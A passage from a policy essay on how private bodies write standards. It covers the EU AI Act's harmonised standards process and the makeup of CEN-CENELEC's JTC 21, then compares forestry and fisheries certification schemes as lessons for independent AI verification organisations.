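Unlike California, the European Union has kept a public alternative to private standards. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write technical rules itself when private standards are late or inadequate. But private bodies still normally draft the standards, including on questions that European standards committees had not faced before, such as how much bias a hiring system may show.

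### From the Act to a cited standard

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students or help run critical infrastructure. Companies that put these systems on the market must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The Act states these essential requirements in general terms. For instance, Article 9 requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "acceptable", a word that also caused problems in SB 813.

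A standard that gives such a requirement its detail normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests it. The first AI request, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and cybersecurity.
2. Experts draft it. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has five working groups, which try to reach consensus on each text.
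3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, and the national bodies vote.
4. The national bodies vote again on the final text. Larger countries' votes carry more weight.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 then presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

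For most high-risk systems, the developer then checks its own compliance with the criteria the committee wrote. The EU thus usually separates writing the criteria from judging compliance, while Fathom's scheme gives both tasks to the IVO. However, the developer's own employees may sit on the EU committee.

### Why critics see a democratic deficit

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the main objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission published its draft. They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would decide what the Act's vague duties meant, and that the European Parliament could not veto the result. Hadfield and Clark cite the article when describing the democratic deficit of industry standards.

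European product standards used to deal mainly with matters such as the flammability of toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination.

A hiring system shows why that is harder. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A system that picks out exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it invites women to interview only two-thirds as often as men. If a standard required equal invitation rates, at 50 each, the system would have to reject ten qualified men and invite ten unqualified women. If past discrimination influenced who counts as qualified, the first system will repeat it. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which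 of the two systems is fair.

JTC 21 has had to face this question. Davenport, the convenor of the working group responsible for the draft standard on bias, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. He wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading for measures of bias.

A committee can avoid deciding how much discrimination to tolerate by standardising a procedure. It might tell companies to pick a measure of bias, test for it, record the result and take reasonable steps to reduce the bias. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A company could follow every step and still sell a discriminatory system. The company would then decide how much discrimination to tolerate, because neither the committee nor any public body would have set a limit.

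The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer these legal and political questions. Most of the experts consulted for it also saw prohibitive barriers to participation by civil society groups, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

There is a good case for leaving some detail to standards. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who criticises the use of standards for fundamental rights, accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complicated. She objects to letting private organisations make decisions about rights. The Act does not reserve such decisions, including the choice of a fairness measure, for elected politicians.

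### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added a few whom other people's posts or conference profiles identified as members, and found 143 in all:

| Group | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
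| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one representative, whereas Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is useful but rough. The Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200, so the search missed many people, and the group could not confirm every membership claimed online. Some kinds of members may well have been more likely than others to mention JTC 21, although the group saw no reason to think so. A consultant may advertise the work to attract clients, while a civil servant gains little by doing so.

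The committee's secretariat did not respond when the group asked for a list. The Commission replied in January 2025 and acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

In February 2026, the European Commission gave a different picture in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

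Part of the disagreement may come from how the experts are categorised. In the LinkedIn sample, 65 people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-corporate side would have had a narrow majority. A consultant's independence depends on who the clients are, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to name them publicly. CEN and CENELEC could settle much of the dispute by publishing each expert's employer and, for consultants, the clients who pay for the work.

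### Who votes and who can only comment

Working group members can influence a draft standard but don't vote on its adoption. National bodies vote, after agreeing a position in national committees, where industry is also heavily represented. Industry held 30 of the 52 listed seats on the Dutch AI committee. In France, more than half of AFNOR's committee came from industry and 4% from civil society, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

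A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries supported the same view, and added that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position that the national committee agreed on, so these employees could not vote as Microsoft wished, but they could influence the discussion that led to it.

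EU law tries to correct the imbalance. Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, provides for organisations to represent four groups that would otherwise struggle to take part. People call them Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets their criteria. The Commission gave the Ombudsman their average annual EU grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

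| Organisation | Represents | Average annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These organisations can join any working group, where they have the same rights as other experts. They can also file formal opinions on a draft, and every national body can see those opinions while it votes (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The organisations cannot vote.

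Some of these groups have gained influence. SBS leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management, ETUC chairs the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS mostly observes. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts' protection of fundamental rights. The grants pay for people to read drafts and attend meetings. Public interest groups rarely managed to do this in EPA's air-pollution rulemakings. But if the national bodies ignore a consumer group's opinion, the group has no further right to an answer from them.

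### The Commission's control over the result

The Commission follows the drafting closely. Seven of its officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission is using its own staff to assess the AI standards because EY, the consultancy it hired to assess drafts for earlier laws, takes part in JTC 21.

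A dispute over quality management shows that this control can work. Some experts, particularly from large American technology companies according to one participant, wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard defines risk by its effect on the organisation using it, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company following the international definition could have weighed a danger to job applicants against its own opportunities and profit.

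The Commission ruled that the international standard did not meet the Act's requirements. JTC 21 reviewed the text line by line, kept the parts that fitted the Act and wrote a European standard instead. The argument delayed that work by more than a year, but a public body had stopped a private committee from adopting the wrong objective.

The Commission had firm legal grounds in that case, because the Act defines whose risks matter. It would have weaker grounds for rejecting a lenient threshold for "acceptable" risk, since the Act does not set one. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. Its checklist for reviewers says a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A committee can hardly do both when the requirement is a word like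 "acceptable", because it must either say how much risk the word allows or let each company decide.

After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament may formally object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and Parliament cannot overrule that decision.

Article 41 provides a public fallback, called common specifications. The Commission can adopt these if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights. Complying with common specifications creates the same presumption as complying with a harmonised standard. A company that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

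On paper, the Commission is therefore in a stronger position than FERC, which cannot write an electricity standard itself when NERC submits a poor one. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw want the Commission to use this power routinely. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their proposal that the Commission lead the writing of politically contested rules as common specifications and leave more technical rules to standards bodies.

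Common specifications would put a public body in charge, but they would not guarantee an open procedure. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness in how the Commission prepares them, and recommends keeping them for exceptional cases. The Commission seems reluctant to use the power. In February 2026, ten months after the standards bodies' original deadline, it said it had no plans for common specifications on AI and might fill the gap with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

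### The Court of Justice on private standards

A dispute about a youth centre in Dublin led the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to rule on the legal status of harmonised standards. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the stone swelled, and the building cracked. The contract required stone that met a European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

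In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over the process, which includes requesting the standard, monitoring its development and deciding whether to publish the reference.

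Under that reasoning, the Commission has a duty as well as a power. Europe's own limit on giving public power to private bodies dates from the 1958 *Meroni* case, in which the Court held that a European authority could delegate defined executive tasks to them but not wide discretion over policy. A standard that fixed how much discrimination was acceptable would come close to that limit, particularly if the Commission had only checked the paperwork. The Court has not yet ruled on an AI standard.

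The second ruling concerned public access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that won the American case over ASTM's standards, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards, because they were part of EU law.

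Unlike the American court, the Court of Justice made a public authority hand over standards it had wanted to withhold.

The Commission reads both rulings narrowly. It says a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It would refuse requests for those documents because their release could harm CEN and CENELEC's business. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing who employed the experts.

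The Ombudsman began an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this rule would exclude AI companies from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret.

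Europeans have a right to read finished standards that affect their rights, but for now they have no established right to know who wrote them. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covered minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. The Ombudsman had not published an outcome by mid-October.

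### Delays and the 2025 shortcut

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025, which would have given companies over a year to prepare before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. A presentation distributed by the Council of the European Union shows that a new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month as the duties, and that the standards bodies expected to finish some work even later.

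In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that won approval at the public enquiry could skip the final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so anyone who objected would have to wait for a response.

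The standards bodies could therefore have published the standard on bias with a serious flaw that a consumer group had already pointed out, and responded to the group only afterwards. The Commission could still have refused to cite the standard. But comments and opinions are the main formal powers of groups without a vote, and the change allowed the standards bodies to postpone their answers.

The leaders of several AI standards projects asked the boards to restore the usual procedure, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They said that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that committee members also warned of serious unintended consequences.

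CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the Annex III organisations. The working groups would see each draft and make final comments before the enquiry, which would stay open to everyone. These were real safeguards, but they came after a small group had settled most of the text. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that JTC 21's chair had prepared a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

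EN 18286, the quality management standard that replaced ISO/IEC 42001 in JTC 21's plans, did not need the shortcut. The working group agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records a formal vote that closed on 11 June. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication as the first supporting the Act, more than three years after the Commission's original request.

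EN 18286 covers how companies should organise their quality management, which is probably easier to agree on than a limit on bias or risk. Publication did not give it legal force. The June catalogue entry listed it as not harmonised, and the Commission starts its final review only after publication.

The more contested standards have taken longer. In November 2025, the working groups were still dealing with experts' requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft and expected only working drafts on bias and datasets that December. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 had published 18 documents by September 2026 and had 35 under development. Apart from EN 18286, the major publications the site listed were technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

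The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were not ready, and the EU agreed in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July, days before the duties were originally due to begin. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

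A job applicant therefore has to wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection against a biased hiring system. The EU's elected institutions approved the delay, but they did so because a private committee had not finished its work. The Commission could have prepared common specifications as a backup when the first deadline passed. Companies would then have had public rules to follow, and the standards bodies would have had a stronger reason to hurry.

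### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012 and cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the proposal includes binding deadlines and a digital platform for tracking progress, and the Commission estimates that it would save businesses €300 million a year.

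Several of the changes concern legitimacy as well as speed. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency requirements. People could read standards developed under EU law for free in dedicated repositories, which would implement the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling without requiring a separate request for each document. The regulation would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications.

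ANEC, the consumer organisation, had supported revising the regulation but warned against sacrificing inclusiveness for speed. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* argues that standards should follow political decisions. It asks the Commission for clearer requests and a permanent team of experts from several disciplines to assess the results. Clearer requests would help most with the AI standards, because the Commission could state which measure of bias to use, or how much risk is acceptable, before drafting starts.

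SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

The proposal would also let the Commission send urgent or highly specialised requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the third recognised body, which covers telecommunications. The Commission could then have someone else write a standard, which FERC cannot do. A specialist AI testing organisation might be able to write one much faster than JTC 21. But the public would have even less say than it does in JTC 21 unless the organisation had to admit consumer and labour groups and hold a public enquiry. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the regulation, and they can add those conditions.

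## Competing certification schemes in forestry and fisheries

Private organisations have written the sustainability standards behind the main forestry and fisheries labels since the 1990s, and no public body chooses which organisations write them. In forestry, these organisations have competed for the same companies. Their record is the longest available test of whether competition raises or lowers private standards.

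Forest companies pick a standard and then pick a certifier, the industry's term for a private verifier, to check them against it. If IVOs wrote their own criteria, a developer would make both choices by picking an IVO, whether it wanted an easier standard or an easier inspector.

### Rival forestry standards

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Many leading environmental groups then turned to labelling, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues explain in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (2007). In 1993 these groups joined timber traders and community groups to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers.

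The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's national trade body, responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), a scheme more favourable to companies. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) is an umbrella body that recognises national schemes, including SFI.

Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004), in *Governing through markets*, studied competition between the FSC and rival industry and landowner schemes in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. They compared the politics in each place to explain why the FSC won more acceptance in some than in others. Companies may accept a scheme because its requirements are weak, so acceptance does not show that a scheme is strict.

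Researchers who did study strictness disagreed about whether the rival standards were rising, falling or converging. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to different ideas of what "strict" means. They separated three:

- **Scope** is the range of issues a standard covers, for example whether it mentions logging beside streams at all.
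- **Prescriptiveness** is how far the standard imposes a requirement instead of leaving the matter to the company.
- **Performance level** is where a requirement sets the limit, such as 10 or 30 metres of untouched trees along the bank.

A comparison of the FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016 found that the two covered a similar range of issues and that neither changed its scope much. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so faster, so the gap between them widened. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them.

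SFI often used language close to the FSC's without the mandatory thresholds. The comparison by Judge-Lord and colleagues includes these examples:

| Issue | FSC (United States) | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Obtain free, prior and informed consent | Have a written policy that commits to respecting their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Leave legacy trees standing and restore some old growth | Support programmes for conserving old growth |
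| Threatened species | Survey for them or assume they are present | Have a programme to protect them at known sites |

Competition therefore did not weaken the written rules, but the weaker standard did not become as strict as its rival either, at least on the requirements that cost money to meet. The same could happen with AI. One IVO might set a maximum uplift for novices attempting to make biological weapons, while another might only require developers to "have a process for assessing" that danger. A customer who compared only the topics each standard covers would see no difference.

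It is hard to say how much of the tightening came from rivalry. Both schemes began to address carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else. The FSC later made its international standards more prescriptive, but according to *Biodiversity conservation through forest certification*, the FSC was responding to critics who found its national versions inconsistent.

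Campaigners do not always win stricter rules. In 2025 the FSC revised how it applies its rules on corporate accountability. The groups quoted in Mongabay's *Critics say FSC update risks weakening accountability for forest harm* (2025) had taken part in the review but thought it favoured corporate voices. They said a narrower definition of a corporate group could shield parts of large conglomerates from scrutiny.

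### Rival certifiers under one standard

An FSC label looks the same to shoppers whichever certifier did the audit, so companies have an incentive to look for a lenient one. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2023) measured how strong that incentive is. After each annual audit, FSC certifiers publish a report listing the violations they found, which the forest manager must correct to obtain or keep the certificate. Isman collected the reports for forests that held a certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019, and analyzed more than 6,000 observations from the Americas and large parts of Asia.

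A certifier with badly run forests will find more violations, so Isman adjusted for the characteristics of the forests and audits, and for the likelihood that better-run forests choose different certifiers. After these adjustments, the least rigorous certifier reported about a third as many violations as the most rigorous one. On average, companies would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. This estimate depends on the assumptions of a statistical model of companies' choices, but it is consistent with what Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

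Isman could compare the certifiers because they all applied the same standard and published their reports. PEFC does not publish its audit results, so Isman could not do the same analysis for it.

The FSC's remedy is Assurance Services International (ASI), which inspects certifiers and can suspend them. Isman found that ASI inspections were associated with about twice as many reported violations. This offers some support for having a public agency repeat some of an IVO's tests.

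Stricter audits can, however, drive companies out of a voluntary scheme. Isman simulated the suspension of the most lenient certifier and found that almost 6% of participants would drop out. The total number of violations that certifiers reported would still rise by 2.5%, because the remaining companies would face tougher audits. Raising the minimum level of rigour kept increasing this total until the minimum reached roughly three and a half times its starting point, after which departures outweighed the gains. By this estimate, the FSC could have been much stricter before it did more harm than good.

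A real change in the rules had a similar effect. In 2014 the FSC began to require certified companies to preserve at least 80% of any intact forest landscape, meaning a large area still in its natural state. Isman and co-authors found that Russian concessions containing such forest then became less likely to join the scheme or stay in it than concessions without it. Worldwide, the area of FSC-certified forest stagnated between 2013 and 2019, according to *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* (2022), even though governments had begun to write the label into purchasing and trade policies.

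Ending the company's choice of certifier might help more than changing who pays. The Gujarat experiment combined these two reforms. In a behavioural experiment on supplier audits, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* found that taking away the supplier's choice of auditor might be enough to reduce leniency, even if the supplier still paid the auditor.

### Results in the forest

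A stricter standard matters only if it changes what happens to forests. If certified forests lose 1% of their tree cover a year and uncertified forests lose 3%, certification may have caused the difference, or careful managers may have been more likely to apply. To separate the two explanations, researchers compare changes in certified forests with changes in uncertified forests that were similar before certification.

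Isman reviews several studies of this kind. Most found no significant effect of certification on forest loss, though a few found one. A study can miss a modest benefit, and data on tree cover don't measure safety equipment for loggers or the rights of nearby villages, which the FSC also covers. Still, after three decades, there is only weak evidence that the most demanding forestry label reduces forest loss.

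This may be partly because the standard missed an important kind of damage. *Roadless space is greatly diminished by logging in intact forest landscapes* (2016) found that roadless areas had shrunk in certified logging concessions in the Congo Basin. Certification may not have been the cause, because well-funded companies could afford both a certificate and a dense road network. But the FSC's rules concentrated on the amount of timber cut and the size of the trees, so a company could comply with those limits and still open up the forest with roads.

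### The Marine Stewardship Council

The conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood processors, founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997. Environmental groups, academics, seafood companies and retailers spent two years drafting its criteria. The MSC owns the standard and the blue label, but independent certifiers assess the fisheries. Each fishery chooses and pays its certifier. In the early 2010s, the MSC estimated that an assessment usually cost between $15,000 and $120,000.

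The certifier scores a fishery out of 100 on 28 indicators, grouped under three principles: healthy fish stocks, low impact on the ecosystem and effective management. The fishery must score at least 60 on every indicator and average at least 80 under each principle. If it scores between 60 and 80 on an indicator, it can still carry the label but must raise that score to 80 within five years.

Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues (2010), in *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis*, pointed out that a certifier known for lenient readings of the standard could expect more clients, as well as income from annual audits of the fisheries it passed. The indicators leave room for leniency because scoring is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a certifier may have to decide whether a fishery's effect on seabirds deserves a 75 or an 80, and that score determines whether the fishery has to change its practices.

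Outsiders can formally object to the certifier's decision. Under the procedure in force in the early 2010s, an objector had to file within 15 days of the final report and pay a fee, which the MSC cut from a maximum of £15,000 to £5,000 in August 2010. A lawyer from the MSC's list then adjudicated. Objectors had to show, among other things, that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision" on the evidence, so a decision could stand even if it was wrong.

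### How many objections succeed

*A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) covers all 19 formal objections made up to that time. Only one, from the government body Marine Scotland, had prevented a certification. It concerned mackerel boats from the Faroe Islands, which had left international talks and set their own catch limits. The 17 fisheries certified despite objections made up 12% of the certified fisheries with available data, but they landed 35% of the certified catch.

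Christian and colleagues concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and too open to generous interpretation. Several of them worked for organisations that had filed objections and lost, including Greenpeace and Oceana, which is a reason to check their argument against the cases. The Pacific hake case supports part of it.

Hake managers in the United States and Canada aimed to keep the stock at 40% of its unfished size. The stock was below that level and falling when the MSC assessment began in 2007. Managers still set record catch limits in 2008, and Canadian government scientists, unusually, published a dissent. A new stock assessment in 2009 supported the dissenters, but the certifier left it out because it had appeared while the certification was under way. Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected. The adjudicator ruled that MSC procedure allowed the omission, and added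 that the new figures would not have prevented certification, because the stock was projected to fall only to the standard's lower limit.

Even a perfectly conducted objection could not have succeeded on that point, because the standard allowed the risk. The hake stock did not collapse, but it was still below its target in 2012.

The MSC sent the journal a formal response, WholeFoods Magazine reported. It argues that an objection can succeed without blocking the certificate. The MSC has since counted objections in 46 completed assessments from 2001 onwards, and says four in five of them led to a change, such as a different score or an extra condition. Two fisheries failed to get certified. Objectors to Chile's southern hake fishery worried that its fishing gear might trap albatrosses, and the fishery agreed to collect better data and reduce the danger.

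SkeenaWild, a Canadian conservation group that objected unsuccessfully to the recertification of Alaska's salmon fishery, gives a very different number, stating that about 95% of objections are dismissed. Both sides may be describing nearly the same record. Objectors failed to stop the certificate in all but two of 46 assessments, or about 96%, while the MSC counts any change as an outcome. Neither figure measures how much the changes mattered, since an extra year of data collection and a ban on a type of net would each count once.

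Competitors sometimes object as well. A trade association of American fishing companies challenged the certification of Russian pollock. *Independent Adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery* reports that the fishery was cleared, but with what the MSC called a strengthened outcome. A rival is a useful critic because it has money, technical knowledge and a selfish reason to find mistakes. AI developers might be useful critics too if an IVO's rules let them challenge each other's results.

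### The 2025 changes to objections

On 27 February 2025 the MSC introduced a new objections procedure as a 12-month pilot. An adjudicator still decides whether the objector is eligible, but ASI now investigates most complaints and can require the certifier to correct its report. Formal hearings are held only in exceptional cases. The MSC expects most objections to take two or three months, compared with up to nine before, and says the parties will spend less on lawyers and travel. In 2009 a Danish conservation society withdrew its objection to a mussel fishery because it could not afford to continue.

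The new rules also do not allow objections to the standard itself. An objector can argue that a certifier had no good grounds for scoring a fishery at 80, but not that the standard should demand more than 80. People who want a stricter standard have to take part in the MSC's periodic reviews, such as the consultation described by Strong (2026) in *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards*.

That division makes sense, since 46 disputes could otherwise have produced 46 versions of the standard. It also means that the objection procedure cannot fix a lenient standard. ASI reviewed 50 old objections and agreed with the adjudicators in over 95% of them. The MSC took this as reassurance, but it shows that ASI would probably be as demanding as the adjudicators, whom Christian and colleagues thought were not demanding enough.

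The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) objected to the certification of the Antarctic krill fishery in 2009 and lost. On 2 March 2026 it objected to a new recertification, citing climate change and setbacks in management (ASOC, *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery*, 2026). SeafoodSource's *Aker, NGO coalition to continue research collaboration despite split opinions* reports the industry's view that the early closure of the 2025 season "shows that the system works".

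### Certified fish stocks

Even the health of certified stocks is in dispute, because researchers define "overfished" differently. Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss reported in 2012 that 31% of certified stocks were overfished, counting any stock smaller than the size that would produce the largest sustainable catch. Scientists working with the MSC replied in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2013) that this was not the internationally accepted definition, and that a stock is overfished only when it falls below about half that size. They also argued that some of the stock estimates were unrealistic.

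If a fish stock would yield its largest sustainable catch at 100,000 tonnes and now stands at 70,000, Froese and Proelss would call it overfished. The MSC would call it depleted and in need of rebuilding, but could certify it if it were already recovering. By the MSC's own assessment, 27% of 45 certified stocks were depleted and fishing was too heavy on 16%.

These percentages cover only certified stocks. They show what was allowed under the label, but not whether certification helped. Finding that out would require tracking similar uncertified stocks over the same years.

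### Where the comparison with AI holds

Forest and fish labels resemble AI verification more closely than the UL mark does, because they protect people other than the buyer. Eating overfished hake, for example, does not harm the person who eats it. Weil doubted that buyers would pay to protect other people, but these labels show that some will. After the MSC certified an American albacore tuna fishery in 2007, the price its fishermen received rose by 32%, although other causes may have contributed.

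Large buyers, however, mostly reward companies for having a label, regardless of how strict the test behind it was. Walmart pledged in 2006 to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011. Christian and colleagues say this pressured the MSC to certify big fisheries faster. The journalists' network ICIJ says forestry labels have become "virtual must-haves" for companies that trade in timber. If insurers or public buyers asked AI developers for an audit by any designated IVO, they could similarly create strong demand for certificates but little demand for strict audits.

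The trade-off between strictness and participation would also apply under California's signed Act, since a developer can choose not to use an IVO. It would not apply in the same way under Illinois's law or the FRONTIER Act, which require large developers to be audited. Those developers could still look for a lenient auditor, but they could not avoid a strict regime by going without certification.

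### Where it breaks down

Campaigners can photograph a clear-cut hillside, and researchers can measure tree cover from satellites without asking the owner. Outsiders learned from such evidence that certification often made little difference. They can also test a released AI model, but not one that a developer uses only internally, and few could safely check whether a model helps to make a virus. Even when forest damage is visible, labels can be dishonest, because timber is hard to trace once it enters the supply chain. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) cites an estimate by the campaign group Earthsight that FSC fraud is worth billions of dollars a year.

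Forestry and fisheries schemes have far more participants than a scheme for frontier AI developers would. *Record Number of Fisheries Engaged in MSC Global Program* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that the MSC had 789 fisheries in its programme in 2026. Five frontier developers, each audited once a year, would need 1,200 years to produce the 6,000 observations Isman used to compare certifiers. An agency that wanted to know which IVO was lenient would therefore have to repeat the tests itself. Departures would also matter more. A forestry scheme that lost 6% of its members could still improve forests overall, but if one of five developers left a voluntary AI scheme, it might be the one with the most dangerous model.

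The most important difference is how much time there is to correct a bad standard. The FSC and the MSC have had decades to hear complaints, study the damage and revise their rules. Some of that damage is permanent, since nobody can replace an ancient forest, but it usually builds up gradually and in one place at a time. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause its worst harm before anybody revised the test.

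This makes the MSC's five-year conditions a poor precedent for the most serious AI risks. An IVO could reasonably give a developer time to improve its record-keeping after releasing a model. It should not allow this when the model has failed a test for biological weapons risk, and an agency could write that rule into its criteria for designating IVOs.

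## Who sits on the boards, who votes and who pays

The FSC's environmental, social and economic chambers vote separately, so timber companies cannot change its rules if either of the other two chambers objects. Defenders of private standard-writing could give outsiders similar power over AI standards by requiring each IVO to have a multistakeholder board, with seats divided among groups such as industry, civil society, labour and academia. The outsiders' control would depend on how many votes a standard needs to pass, who picks the board members and who pays for the work.

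### How many votes it takes

FSC (2025) sets out the voting rules for its October 2025 general assembly. A motion passes if it wins more than half of the votes cast in every chamber and at least two-thirds of the total. Each of the three chambers has a third of the voting power, so half of one chamber, or a sixth of the total, can block a motion that everyone else supports. A motion with 60% support in every chamber also fails, because it falls short of two-thirds overall.

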